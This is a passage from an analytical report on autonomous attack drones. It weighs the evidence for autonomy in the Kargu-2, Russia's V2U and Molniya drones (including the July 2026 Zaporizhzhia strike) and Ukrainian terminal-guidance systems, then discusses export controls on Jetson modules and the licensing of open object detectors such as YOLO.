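Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the difference may lie only in the control software. Armies would be very reluctant to let inspectors read that software, and even if they allowed it, they could load another version after the inspectors left.

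Investigators can sometimes learn more from a wreck. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that lacking any means of receiving commands would be strong evidence that a drone had operated autonomously. He also thinks that lacking a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it could not have done so. The second test looks less dependable, since small object detectors can run on ordinary processors.

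Neither test helps much with a drone that has both a radio and the software to attack without an operator. Flight logs and stored video might show what happened, but the explosion can destroy them, and military drones may encrypt their data. Even a log showing that the radio was working would not establish whether the operator chose the target or only watched. Investigators have since had more evidence to examine in Ukraine, where both sides lose huge numbers of drones.

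The pattern of an attack can also suggest whether the weapons were autonomous. Hundreds of drones that adapt to events together probably don't have a pilot each, and a reaction within a fraction of a second is too fast for a human. But a single drone diving at a truck could be either piloted or autonomous.

Altmann proposes requiring states to keep proof that a human controlled each attack. The army would record what the operator saw, the commands given and the operator's hands on the controls. It would keep the recording but give an international body a short code calculated from it, known as a hash. Months later, that body could ask for the recording and calculate the code again. If anyone had altered the recording, the codes would not match.

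The scheme would show that a person gave the order, but not that the person had enough time or information to judge the target. It also needs a treaty and governments willing to cooperate, so it would have been of little use in Libya, where several governments were already breaking an arms embargo and not answering the UN's questions about it.

### A fixed gun and a roaming drone

In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain why older automatic weapons, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have caused relatively little concern. They stay in one place, their users are nearby, and their targets are simple to define. The SGR-A1 clearly meets only the first condition. Its operator may be in a distant bunker, and its targets are people, whose legal status can change in seconds. Its defenders therefore have to base their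 case on its location.

A drone lacks that advantage. A gun with a range of 800 metres can reach at most about 2 square kilometres, while a drone with a range of 10 kilometres can reach any point in about 314. No army could reliably keep civilians out of an area that size during an offensive, and the one in Libya ran along a coast with inhabited towns such as Sabratha and Surman.

Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets unless they are *hors de combat*, so the attacks the Panel described were not unlawful merely because Haftar's troops were running away. But other people use the same roads, and software that looked for people or vehicles would have had trouble telling them from soldiers. The Panel reported a shipment of more than 600 civilian four-wheel-drives to Haftar's side for conversion into armed trucks, so similar vehicles could have been carrying fighters or families.

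The rule that every person is an enemy would usually be right in the Korean Demilitarized Zone but could easily be wrong on a Libyan road. If a Kargu-2 was flying there without a data link, its operator could not have stopped an attack.

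## Russia's V2U and Molniya drones and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

In Ukraine, investigators have opened crashed Russian drones and read some of the files on their computers, whereas the UN's experts on Libya did not list any drone's software among their sources. Two cheap models have drawn most of the attention: the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in June 2025, and a version of the Molniya, a mass-produced attack drone, that flies without an operator. Ukrainian officials say that one of these Molniyas killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The evidence that it was choosing its own target is much better than the evidence about the Kargu-2, but nearly all of it comes from one side in the war, and none of it shows that the software was searching for people.

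### What Ukrainian intelligence said about the V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven drone that dives into its target and explodes. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, first noticed it at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. Russia is first known to have used it in combat in February 2025. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects captured drones, thought Russia was flying 30 to 50 of them a day.

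On 9 June 2025 HUR announced that the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". But it had also found mobile-phone equipment with a Ukrainian SIM card in the drone, which a pilot could use to fly it by hand. So, as with the Kargu-2, it was impossible to tell from a strike alone whether the software had picked the target.

The best-known V2U attack took place that May in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven drones formed a circle in the air and then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a nearby market. He believed that the drones had detected these targets and attacked on their own. John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, suggests that if Beskrestnov was right, the software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed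 it to attack civilian vehicles, since both armies use them. Alternatively, a pilot controlling the drones over the phone network could have chosen the market.

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that software can learn to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look unlike anything else a drone is likely to see. An ordinary car carrying soldiers is harder to identify because it looks like any other car unless the drone sees people in uniform getting in. The article also cautions that it was unclear what the V2U's developers had trained it to attack.

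### What CSIS concluded in 2026

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, goes further than HUR did and concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", the V2U. The main reason is that the drones Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication.

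Nobody can order a drone without a modem to attack or to stop once it has launched. But the missing modem doesn't prove that the software chooses targets, since the drone could be flying to stored coordinates. CSIS therefore also relies on how the drones behaved. Its main example is an attack by seven V2Us in May 2025, evidently the one on Velykyi Burluk, in which it says the drones left a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians. Establishing that would require knowing the plan. The attack is the best evidence that the drones picked their own targets, but a pilot could still have been involved, because the missing modems, which are the best evidence against a pilot, date from the autumn.

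The report also contains the most direct link between a free detector and a weapon in any of these cases. It says the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained version of YOLOv5, which Ultralytics released publicly in 2020. According to CSIS, this lets the drone recognise vehicles, infrastructure and "human activity" from contrast, shape and motion, "rather than semantic classification". That description is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which assigns a category to every box it draws around an object. "Human activity" might mean the "person" category that comes with the standard model, one the developers added, or something vaguer. It is impossible to tell which without the drone's list of categories.

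### A Molniya without an operator

The ordinary Molniya began as a garage project by Russian volunteers, who built it from foam and plywood for about $300. The Russian state then paid for mass production, and in September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model. A pilot chooses the target and locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the connection, camera software keeps the drone pointed at whatever stands out from the background. CSIS says this software does not recognise kinds of objects, so it provides only terminal guidance towards the target the pilot chose.

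The newer version has a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that it navigates, searches for a target and makes the final attack by itself. Because it has no radio link to a pilot, there is no control signal to jam or detect. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), mentions another likely motive: drone pilots have themselves become prime targets. These are strong military reasons to remove the pilot, even if software is no better at judging whom to attack.

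It is unclear how many of these drones Russia has used. Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026. On 3 July Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that the Russians had begun deploying them "en masse" there (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). But Euromaidan Press put all Molniya launches in that direction at no more than ten a day, and in August Kramer still called the AI system experimental.

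Loose use of "AI" makes the counting harder. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Russia has begun using AI on regular Molniyas on all fronts. He could mean autonomous target selection or the terminal guidance that CSIS says mass-produced Molniyas already had.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

According to a reconstruction by Ukrainian officials and experts, about six drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Operators had programmed the one that killed the three civilians to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, its software chose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks" in Kramer's words, because its developers had trained it to recognise them.

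The drone did not reach the tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

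The first official account was different. That day Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and said a drone had struck the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. Early casualty counts often change, but the discrepancy in location matters more because a drone that reached the station would have done roughly what its operators wanted. Another drone in the group may have hit the station, or Fedorov may have counted the surrounding area as part of it.

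Some later summaries are wrong. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone missed it.

### An error of flight

The drone killed these three people because it flew into a building. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that its software mistook a person, or the wall, for a propane tank. It may have recognised a tank correctly and then failed to get past the building, or it may not have found a tank yet. In either case, a more accurate detector would probably not have saved anyone. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up a propane tank at a city petrol station, which might well have killed more people.

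Humans decided to attack the station. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if an army depends on it. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. The reason for choosing these targets is unclear. If the station had no military use, choosing it as a target violated the rule of distinction, whatever the drone's software did after takeoff.

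The lack of a pilot may still have contributed to the deaths. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the building, or seen people below and turned away. A pilot might also have continued the attack or crashed into the same wall. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that weapons with AI are safer than ordinary shells and unguided bombs, which cannot detect what they will hit. But a camera protects civilians only if the software detects them and calls off the attack, and there is no report that this drone could do so.

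By the Red Cross definition, the drone is probably an autonomous weapon, with "propane tank" as its target profile. Under the American directive, the answer depends on how widely the software searched. Someone could argue that the operators had selected the petrol station as the target and the software only chose where to hit it, as some missiles choose which part of a ship to strike. That argument works if the software searched only at the station, but fails if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it saw on the way, such as one beside a house. In Kramer's account, the software made its choice only once the drone was near the station, which fits the narrower search but doesn't rule out the wider one. The headline's phrase "guided entirely by AI" leaves out the people who picked the station.

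### How strong the evidence is

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and a forensic team examined debris from this attack and others in the city. They found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. By the test that Kallenborn proposed in 2025, this is strong evidence that the drones flew without an operator, and the radio silence of the whole group supports that conclusion. A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, and Euromaidan Press reported that Russia was testing a Molniya of that kind, but a forensic team would be unlikely to overlook the cable. But the missing antennas, like the V2U's missing modem, do not show that the software chose the target.

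The investigators also found Jetson Orin modules, small general-purpose computers that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Times that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but that seems too strong, because the same computer can match camera images to stored pictures of the terrain, hold a lock on a target that a pilot chose, or search for targets. Its presence doesn't show which of these it was doing. The V2Us that HUR described had both a module of this type and a connection to a pilot, and The Insider reports that Ukraine found another module in a Russian cruise missile.

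The files on the module are better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise and attack. The code is the only finding that bears directly on target selection, but it is also the one that outsiders have checked least. Kramer attributes the description of the code to the officials and cites no independent examination.

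Officials showed Times reporters two other drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the modules inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. This establishes what kind of computer was in those two drones, but not what software it ran. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, points out that the article does not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. Tom's Hardware says investigators read modules from the attack as well as from intact drones. But the group had about six drones, so the files may not have come from the one that hit the wall.

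None of this suggests that the officials invented their findings. The physical evidence fits their account, and Beskrestnov had described the same type of drone in the same city three days before the strike. But Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, and it could greatly strengthen its case by letting an independent laboratory copy a module and publish the list of target categories. There may be fewer chances to do this in future. Beskrestnov said that an autonomous Molniya shot down that week carried a mechanism meant to destroy the drone before anyone could examine it.

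Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says the Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident. Nvidia told Gizmodo that its Jetson computers are "not designed for military purposes". The company does not sell them in Russia, although resellers offer them widely.

### Whether the software was looking for people

The reports name only propane tanks from the drone's list. Officials gave them as an example, so the list was probably longer. Kramer mentions "person", "river" and "military truck", but only as examples of what such systems in general can learn to recognise. It is therefore unknown whether people were among this drone's targets.

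The reports do not name the model either, so it is also unknown whether the developers started from a public detector. They can't have used a standard COCO-trained detector unchanged, because COCO's 80 categories do not include propane tanks. They could have fine-tuned a free model, trained their own from scratch or used an open-vocabulary detector. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he meant that the training images were simulated, domain shift could make the software less reliable over real streets, but a crash into a wall is not evidence that this happened.

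The Zaporizhzhia strike is therefore weak evidence about the danger of free person detectors, even though it is the best-documented death in these cases. The V2U is the drone reportedly linked to YOLO, but the CSIS case study of it mentions no deaths.

### What was first about it

Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system caused civilian deaths. The CSIS report had stated in April that Russia kept developing its autonomous drone "despite resulting civilian casualties", but the two statements are compatible because casualties include the wounded. The report probably refers to the Velykyi Burluk attack of May 2025, for which it gives no death toll. That attack is also much less well documented, since the claim that the drones chose their targets rests on how they flew, while in Zaporizhzhia investigators say they have read the code.

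Bondar carefully limited the claim to civilians killed by Russian drones. It therefore leaves out Ukrainian drones, although Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a claim that Ukraine had already let ten drones select and strike targets without human input. It also leaves out landmines, which the Red Cross counts as autonomous weapons and which have killed civilians for generations. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) dropped the limit to civilians and reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That broader claim is much harder to support, because Russia had been flying V2Us at the front for more than a year, and a soldier's death there would rarely lead to a forensic investigation of the drone.

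## Ukraine's drones that keep hold of a target

Ukraine also puts vision software on attack drones, mostly to guide them in the last part of their flight to a target that a person has chosen. This guidance does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, but some Ukrainian drones reportedly find their own targets.

### How terminal guidance works

The usual attack drone at the front is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching its live video. Both armies jam the radio link between drone and pilot, and hills or the curve of the earth can block it, so a drone often loses contact just as it gets close to its target.

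With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, marks it and hands control to the software. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the software stores the target's appearance and keeps following it even if it moves. The drone keeps flying toward the target if its link to the pilot then fails.

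The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. Two Ukrainian soldiers compared the camera picture with a digital map, agreed that they had the right warehouse, and released a drone called the Bumblebee, from a venture led by Eric Schmidt. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the warehouse's outside wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

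Software can follow a marked object without identifying what it is. In a test of a system made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, an unarmed drone repeatedly chased a black SUV. When the pilot's cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, the software also gave him the option to lock on to the van.

A drone that searches for its own target needs a detector to recognise kinds of objects. It can then follow what it finds much as it would follow a target picked by a person, so the main change is that the detector does the picking. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, a CSIS researcher says that target recognition and autonomous flight could already be combined to make a fully autonomous drone, but that Ukraine did not allow this because the software produced too many false alarms. If so, the obstacles were a rule and an error rate,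 and either can change without a new aircraft.

Longer range also weakens the pilot's control. NORDA's early modules could take over for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the limit was 2,000 metres. At 20 metres per second, a module could then fly the drone for up to 100 seconds instead of 20. If the link is down, nobody can call off the attack during that time, even if soldiers raise their hands or a bus stops beside the target.

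### From pet cameras to attack drones

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) profiles one supplier's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who earlier co-founded Petcube. That company has sold about a million cameras that let people watch their pets remotely, throw them treats and entertain them with a laser. Azhnyuk stepped down as its chief executive on the day Russia invaded in 2022, according to DroneXL (2026), and later started two arms companies, The Fourth Law and Odd Systems. He told NPR that he now makes "cameras that fling explosives" at the occupiers.

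These are separate companies, although the summary of an earlier radio item, Kakissis's *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (2026), describes the pet-camera company itself as equipping drones. Neither NPR's later article nor DroneXL reports that Petcube's software went into a weapon. DroneXL does report that Azhnyuk's team used YOLO for image recognition. YOLO is therefore the more direct civilian contribution, and anyone could have downloaded it, whether or not they had worked on pet cameras.

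NPR watched a test outside Kyiv. A pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick, and the unarmed drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres. The company's head of testing said the software was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and that humans select the target.

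Azhnyuk gave NPR a broader description, saying that such software can navigate, fly towards a target or "choose a target autonomously". Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* describes the company's five-stage plan, which begins with terminal guidance and aims at full autonomy. In July 2025 he expected the first demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of that year, and he said the software would transfer easily to other aircraft and to missiles (Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*). So the assurance that humans select the target covers the current product but not the full autonomy the company plans.

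### How often the drones hit

The success rates come mostly from people who sell the technology. In Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025), the company claims that its module makes missions 2 to 5 times as successful and adds only 10 to 20 per cent to the cost. A month earlier, Azhnyuk had claimed 2 to 3 times, according to dev.ua (2025). If the module only doubled the success rate, it would still cut the cost of each successful mission by at least 40 per cent, so an army might want it even if the higher claims are exaggerated.

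CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the best-known figures, reporting that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raises the success rate from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent, and that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a drone that succeeds three times in four needs 1.3 attempts on average. But CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who want foreign money or contracts, and the figures do not come from a controlled trial. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a reasonable radius.

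Technicians who work with these weapons were less enthusiastic, telling The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be right, because the software may well do worse than an expert with a clear signal but better than a novice whose signal is jammed. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes, so the gain may be largest for people who would otherwise fly badly.

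None of these figures shows how often drones attacked the wrong target. If a pilot mistook a family's van for an army vehicle and the drone hit it, the strike would presumably count as a success.

### From June 2025 to autumn 2026

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in June 2025 that promises of an immediate AI drone revolution were "premature". Neither side was using such drones at scale. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, still called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. CSIS's interviewees had put the average recognition range in combat at a kilometre. They may have had better cameras or larger drones in mind, but the gap is a reason for caution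 about any single maker's figure.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones with AI by August 2026, according to a defence ministry statement reported by For-UA (2026). InternetUA (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports Ukraine's claim that strikes using AI had risen tenfold that year, but gives no starting figure, so the total could still be small. In September 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Azhnyuk predicted that most front-line drones would have terminal guidance or something similar within six to nine months. Eleven months later, the ministry still described machine vision on every front-line drone as a goal.

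Evidence that drones now search and strike by themselves is much weaker. A soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (October 2026) describes software that spots a target a kilometre away, before the soldier can see it, and marks it with a little square. That sounds like help for an operator, although the headline translates as "Found, hit. Already without an operator". УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), from September, concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, which suggests that this is not yet routine.

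There are exceptions for narrow tasks. The founder of another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, told The New York Times that it had trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. This is close to what Ukrainian officials say the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was doing. InternetUA describes drones that can recognise dozens of categories of military objects, using parameters an operator sets before launch. It doesn't specify whether such a drone attacks without the operator's approval, which would make it an autonomous weapon, or shows the operator what it has found and waits.

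The Institute for the Study of War's report described a more autonomous Russian drone that reportedly chose its own targets, though only in test groups of two to six. The report's conclusion was mainly about how many autonomous drones there were, and the clearest growth since then has been in drones with terminal guidance.

### Whether people are targets

Ukraine's drones attack people, but that does not show that the software itself looks for people. The soldiers at Borysivka wanted to kill a Russian drone team or drive it off, but they marked a building.

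Developers leave people out of the lists of objects they give reporters. The Fourth Law's tester named vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Another Ukrainian developer, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), named tanks, trenches, roads and riverbanks, which he said his models recognised with 80 to 100 per cent reliability. These were examples, so "person", which comes with the standard YOLO model, could still be on the full lists. The omission also matters less than it might seem, because armies attack trenches and vehicles largely to hit the people in them, and the car in NPR's test, for example, had a driver.

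Terminal guidance does not need a category for people. If a pilot can put the marker on a person and the software can keep tracking something that small, the drone can attack that person, though the pilot still makes the legal judgement.

The one specific claim about drones that killed people without an operator comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, relays his account of ten quadcopters that flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones later found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

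UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence of soldiers dying this way. They are weak evidence that the software selected people, because the attacking drones sent back no video. The software may have detected either the soldiers or the truck they were standing beside.

### The claim about faces and heat

In May 2026 the pro-war Russian channel Dva Mayora ("Two Majors") alleged that new Ukrainian drones were guiding themselves towards facial contours and a heat signature stored on board. *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* (Litnarovych, 2026) notes that the claim is unverified. A Ukrainian channel that analyses public footage thought the video showed a drone with a directional charge that flew up and fired from about 10 metres. Such an attack would not require face software, since a pilot can also fly a drone up to someone's face.

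The claim is also vague, because it could mean software that finds any face or software that recognises a particular soldier. A heat signature could not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, because their bodies are equally warm.

The best confirmation would be an unexploded drone. Investigators would need to find a heat camera, a model trained on faces or human bodies, and evidence, such as flight records, that the model steered the final approach. Someone outside both armies should be able to examine the files. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, already examines downed Russian drones, and inspecting a Ukrainian one the same way would be far more convincing than another video. Both channels have an interest in how people see this war, as does UNITED24 Media, which published Litnarovych's article.

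### The argument from survival

Ukraine argues for autonomy because it is short of soldiers and Russia has more. CSIS describes replacing people in combat with machines as an "existential necessity" for the Ukrainian armed forces. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Gatopoulos and Arhirova in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that "It's about our survival", and that the aim is efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

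Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign answers that the ability to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed", an objection that applies to defenders as well as attackers. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has also warned about losing control of military AI, according to 24 Kanal (2026). Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA, told The New York Times, "I think we created the monster," but he continues the work because of the soldiers buried in his city.

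UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules currently prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets, but that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. CSIS found no legal definition of such weapons in Ukraine, so it is hard to know exactly what the rules forbid. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human verification means much, because operators under pressure will defer to the software, but he expects any country facing an existential threat to use whatever means it has. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wants clearer rules.

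Hoskins is probably right about how governments behave, but the laws of war were written for countries fighting for survival, and they contain no exception to the rule of distinction for the side that is losing. Anyone who defends a weapon as necessary for survival therefore has to show that it is both useful and capable of lawful use. That case is fairly strong for terminal guidance, which counters jamming after a person has judged the target. It also holds for drones that intercept other drones, since those targets have nobody on board.

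The case is harder to make for software that picks out people. Supporters can point to a real military need, because a drone that loses contact soon after launch never gets close enough for a pilot to mark a target. The Institute for the Study of War cites the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said in 2024 that Russian jamming along the front line made it hard to stay connected after launch. But the false alarms that reportedly kept Ukraine from allowing fully autonomous drones would matter most when the target is a person. Ukraine's emergency also cannot justify what later buyers do. The New York Times notes that many of these systems are cheap and that talented coders anywhere could copy and modify them, and Bigun already looks for clients at arms fairs.

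## Whether controls on chips, models and licences can work

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have put cheap computers and free detectors into attack drones. A government could restrict sales of the computers, and developers could attach licence conditions to the detectors. Controls can make the hardware slower and more expensive to obtain, but once a detector is public, they do very little to stop an army or a criminal from using it.

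### The Jetson module

Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson modules in Russian drones. Nvidia sells the modules mainly for robots that need to run AI models without a connection to a data centre. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the company describes them as "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and startups. Ukrainian intelligence catalogued one from a Shahed attack drone in War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025). It was a developer kit, the version for people learning to build with the module.

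US law already forbids anyone to send a Jetson to Russia without a licence. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, covers everything on the Commerce Control List, from missile parts to fairly ordinary electronics, and further lists of industrial goods. It also covers re-exports, so a trader in Hong Kong needs a licence to ship an American module to Moscow. Officials refuse licences by default but consider some applications case by case, including those for safety, farming and medicine. They ask whether the sale would benefit the Russian government or its defence sector, a test that a state-run mountain rescue service might well fail.

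For most other countries the rules are much looser. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* explains that American controls concentrate on data-centre chips and do not typically stop companies from selling low-power modules worldwide. Shilov (2026) states in the summary line of *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that hardware for running AI models locally is not export-controlled. This is roughly right for buyers in most countries, but wrong for buyers in Russia.

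This difference makes resale easy. A distributor can lawfully sell a module to a company in a third country, which sells it to a trader, who sends it on. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* points out that each extra link makes it harder for regulators to know where a processor ends up, and that governments designed export controls around large defence contracts. According to OODA Loop, Nvidia says it cannot track products after selling them. Russia is not just using up old stock. Nvidia released the model found in the Russian cruise missile a year after it stopped selling directly to Russia, and markings described by HotHardware suggest that the module was packaged in 2025.

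*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on customs data, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong shippers in the last five months of 2023. The total covers all Nvidia products, including some Jetsons, and the records do not show that every shipment was unlawful. A module can also arrive inside another company's product. The V2U's computer was a Chinese device built around a Jetson, and Nvidia may not know who buys such devices.

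Smuggling makes modules more expensive, but probably not by enough to matter to a state. If it added $300 to the price of each module, fitting one to each of the 2,200 Molniyas that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 would have cost an extra $660,000. The number of modules needed is a more serious obstacle, because thousands are harder to buy unnoticed than a few dozen. For the same reason, export controls are least useful against a small group that needs only one or two.

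### 705 components

CSIS used Ukrainian intelligence's database of foreign parts to find out whose electronics Russia depends on. The database held more than 5,350 components in January 2026. CSIS selected the drone components that could help run AI on board, which left 705.

| Type of part | Number | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | about 57% |
| Memory units | 122 | about 69% |
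| Sensors | 118 | about 38% |

Roughly 395 of the components, or 56 per cent, were American. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent, but CSIS calls China the main channel through which such parts reach Russia, so the manufacturer's name on a chip does not reliably show who sold it.

CSIS counted every processor that could in theory support AI, whether or not it did, so many of these processors probably never ran a detector. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the 465, and the best-known Swiss-based chip maker, STMicroelectronics, sells vast numbers of small control chips for things like washing machines. Jackson found that only nine of the database's 6,377 records in November 2026 were for Nvidia, and notes that the number of records is not the number of weapons. The figures do show that Russian drone makers rely heavily on foreign electronics. They also suggest that much of this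 hardware is too ordinary to control without controlling consumer electronics in general.

American officials are considering tighter export rules for Nvidia's Jetson chips but have not decided which models to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), which names no source. The article notes that a robot maker who gave up Jetsons would have to revise and retest its software, and that Chinese alternatives may be slower. A foreign company that makes weeding robots, or a university team working on rescue drones, might have to do that work or wait for a licence. Russian engineers would have to do that work too, but they have state support, and small detectors can run on ordinary processors.

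### Why nobody can recall a published detector

Users download a detector such as YOLO as a file and run it on their own computers, where it never needs to contact the developer. Their copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can close a customer's account. YOLOv5, the version reportedly used in the V2U drone, had been public for about five years when Ukraine described the drone.

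US export rules mostly do not cover publicly available object detectors. *Published*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, exempts unclassified software once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The rules therefore do not stop a Russian engineer from downloading YOLO. Exceptions to the exemption include some encryption software and files that let a machine produce a gun.

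A government could add person detectors to the exceptions, with the gun files as a precedent, although a person detector has many uses and a gun file has only one. The change would do nothing about copies already abroad. The first people affected would be researchers, because BIS currently exempts software from fundamental research if they intend to publish it. Without that exemption, a team that had trained a detector to find lost hikers might need a licence before sending it to a foreign colleague.

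### What the licences say

Ultralytics releases its YOLO models under AGPL-3.0, an open-source software licence that permits use for any purpose, including military ones. Its main condition is that anyone who distributes a modified version, or lets others use it over a network, must offer those recipients or users the source code. Companies that want to keep their code secret can buy a commercial licence instead. An army that adapts YOLO for its own drones and gives no copies to outsiders generally doesn't have to publish its code.

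Under the usual definition of open source, a licence may not exclude any field of use, so an open-source licence cannot ban use in weapons. "Responsible AI" licences let people use and share a model freely except for listed uses, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. The licence of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that helped popularise the format, does not single out military use, but OlmoEarth's licence does. So does Meta's policy for its Llama language models, although Meta later made exceptions for the United States and some allies.

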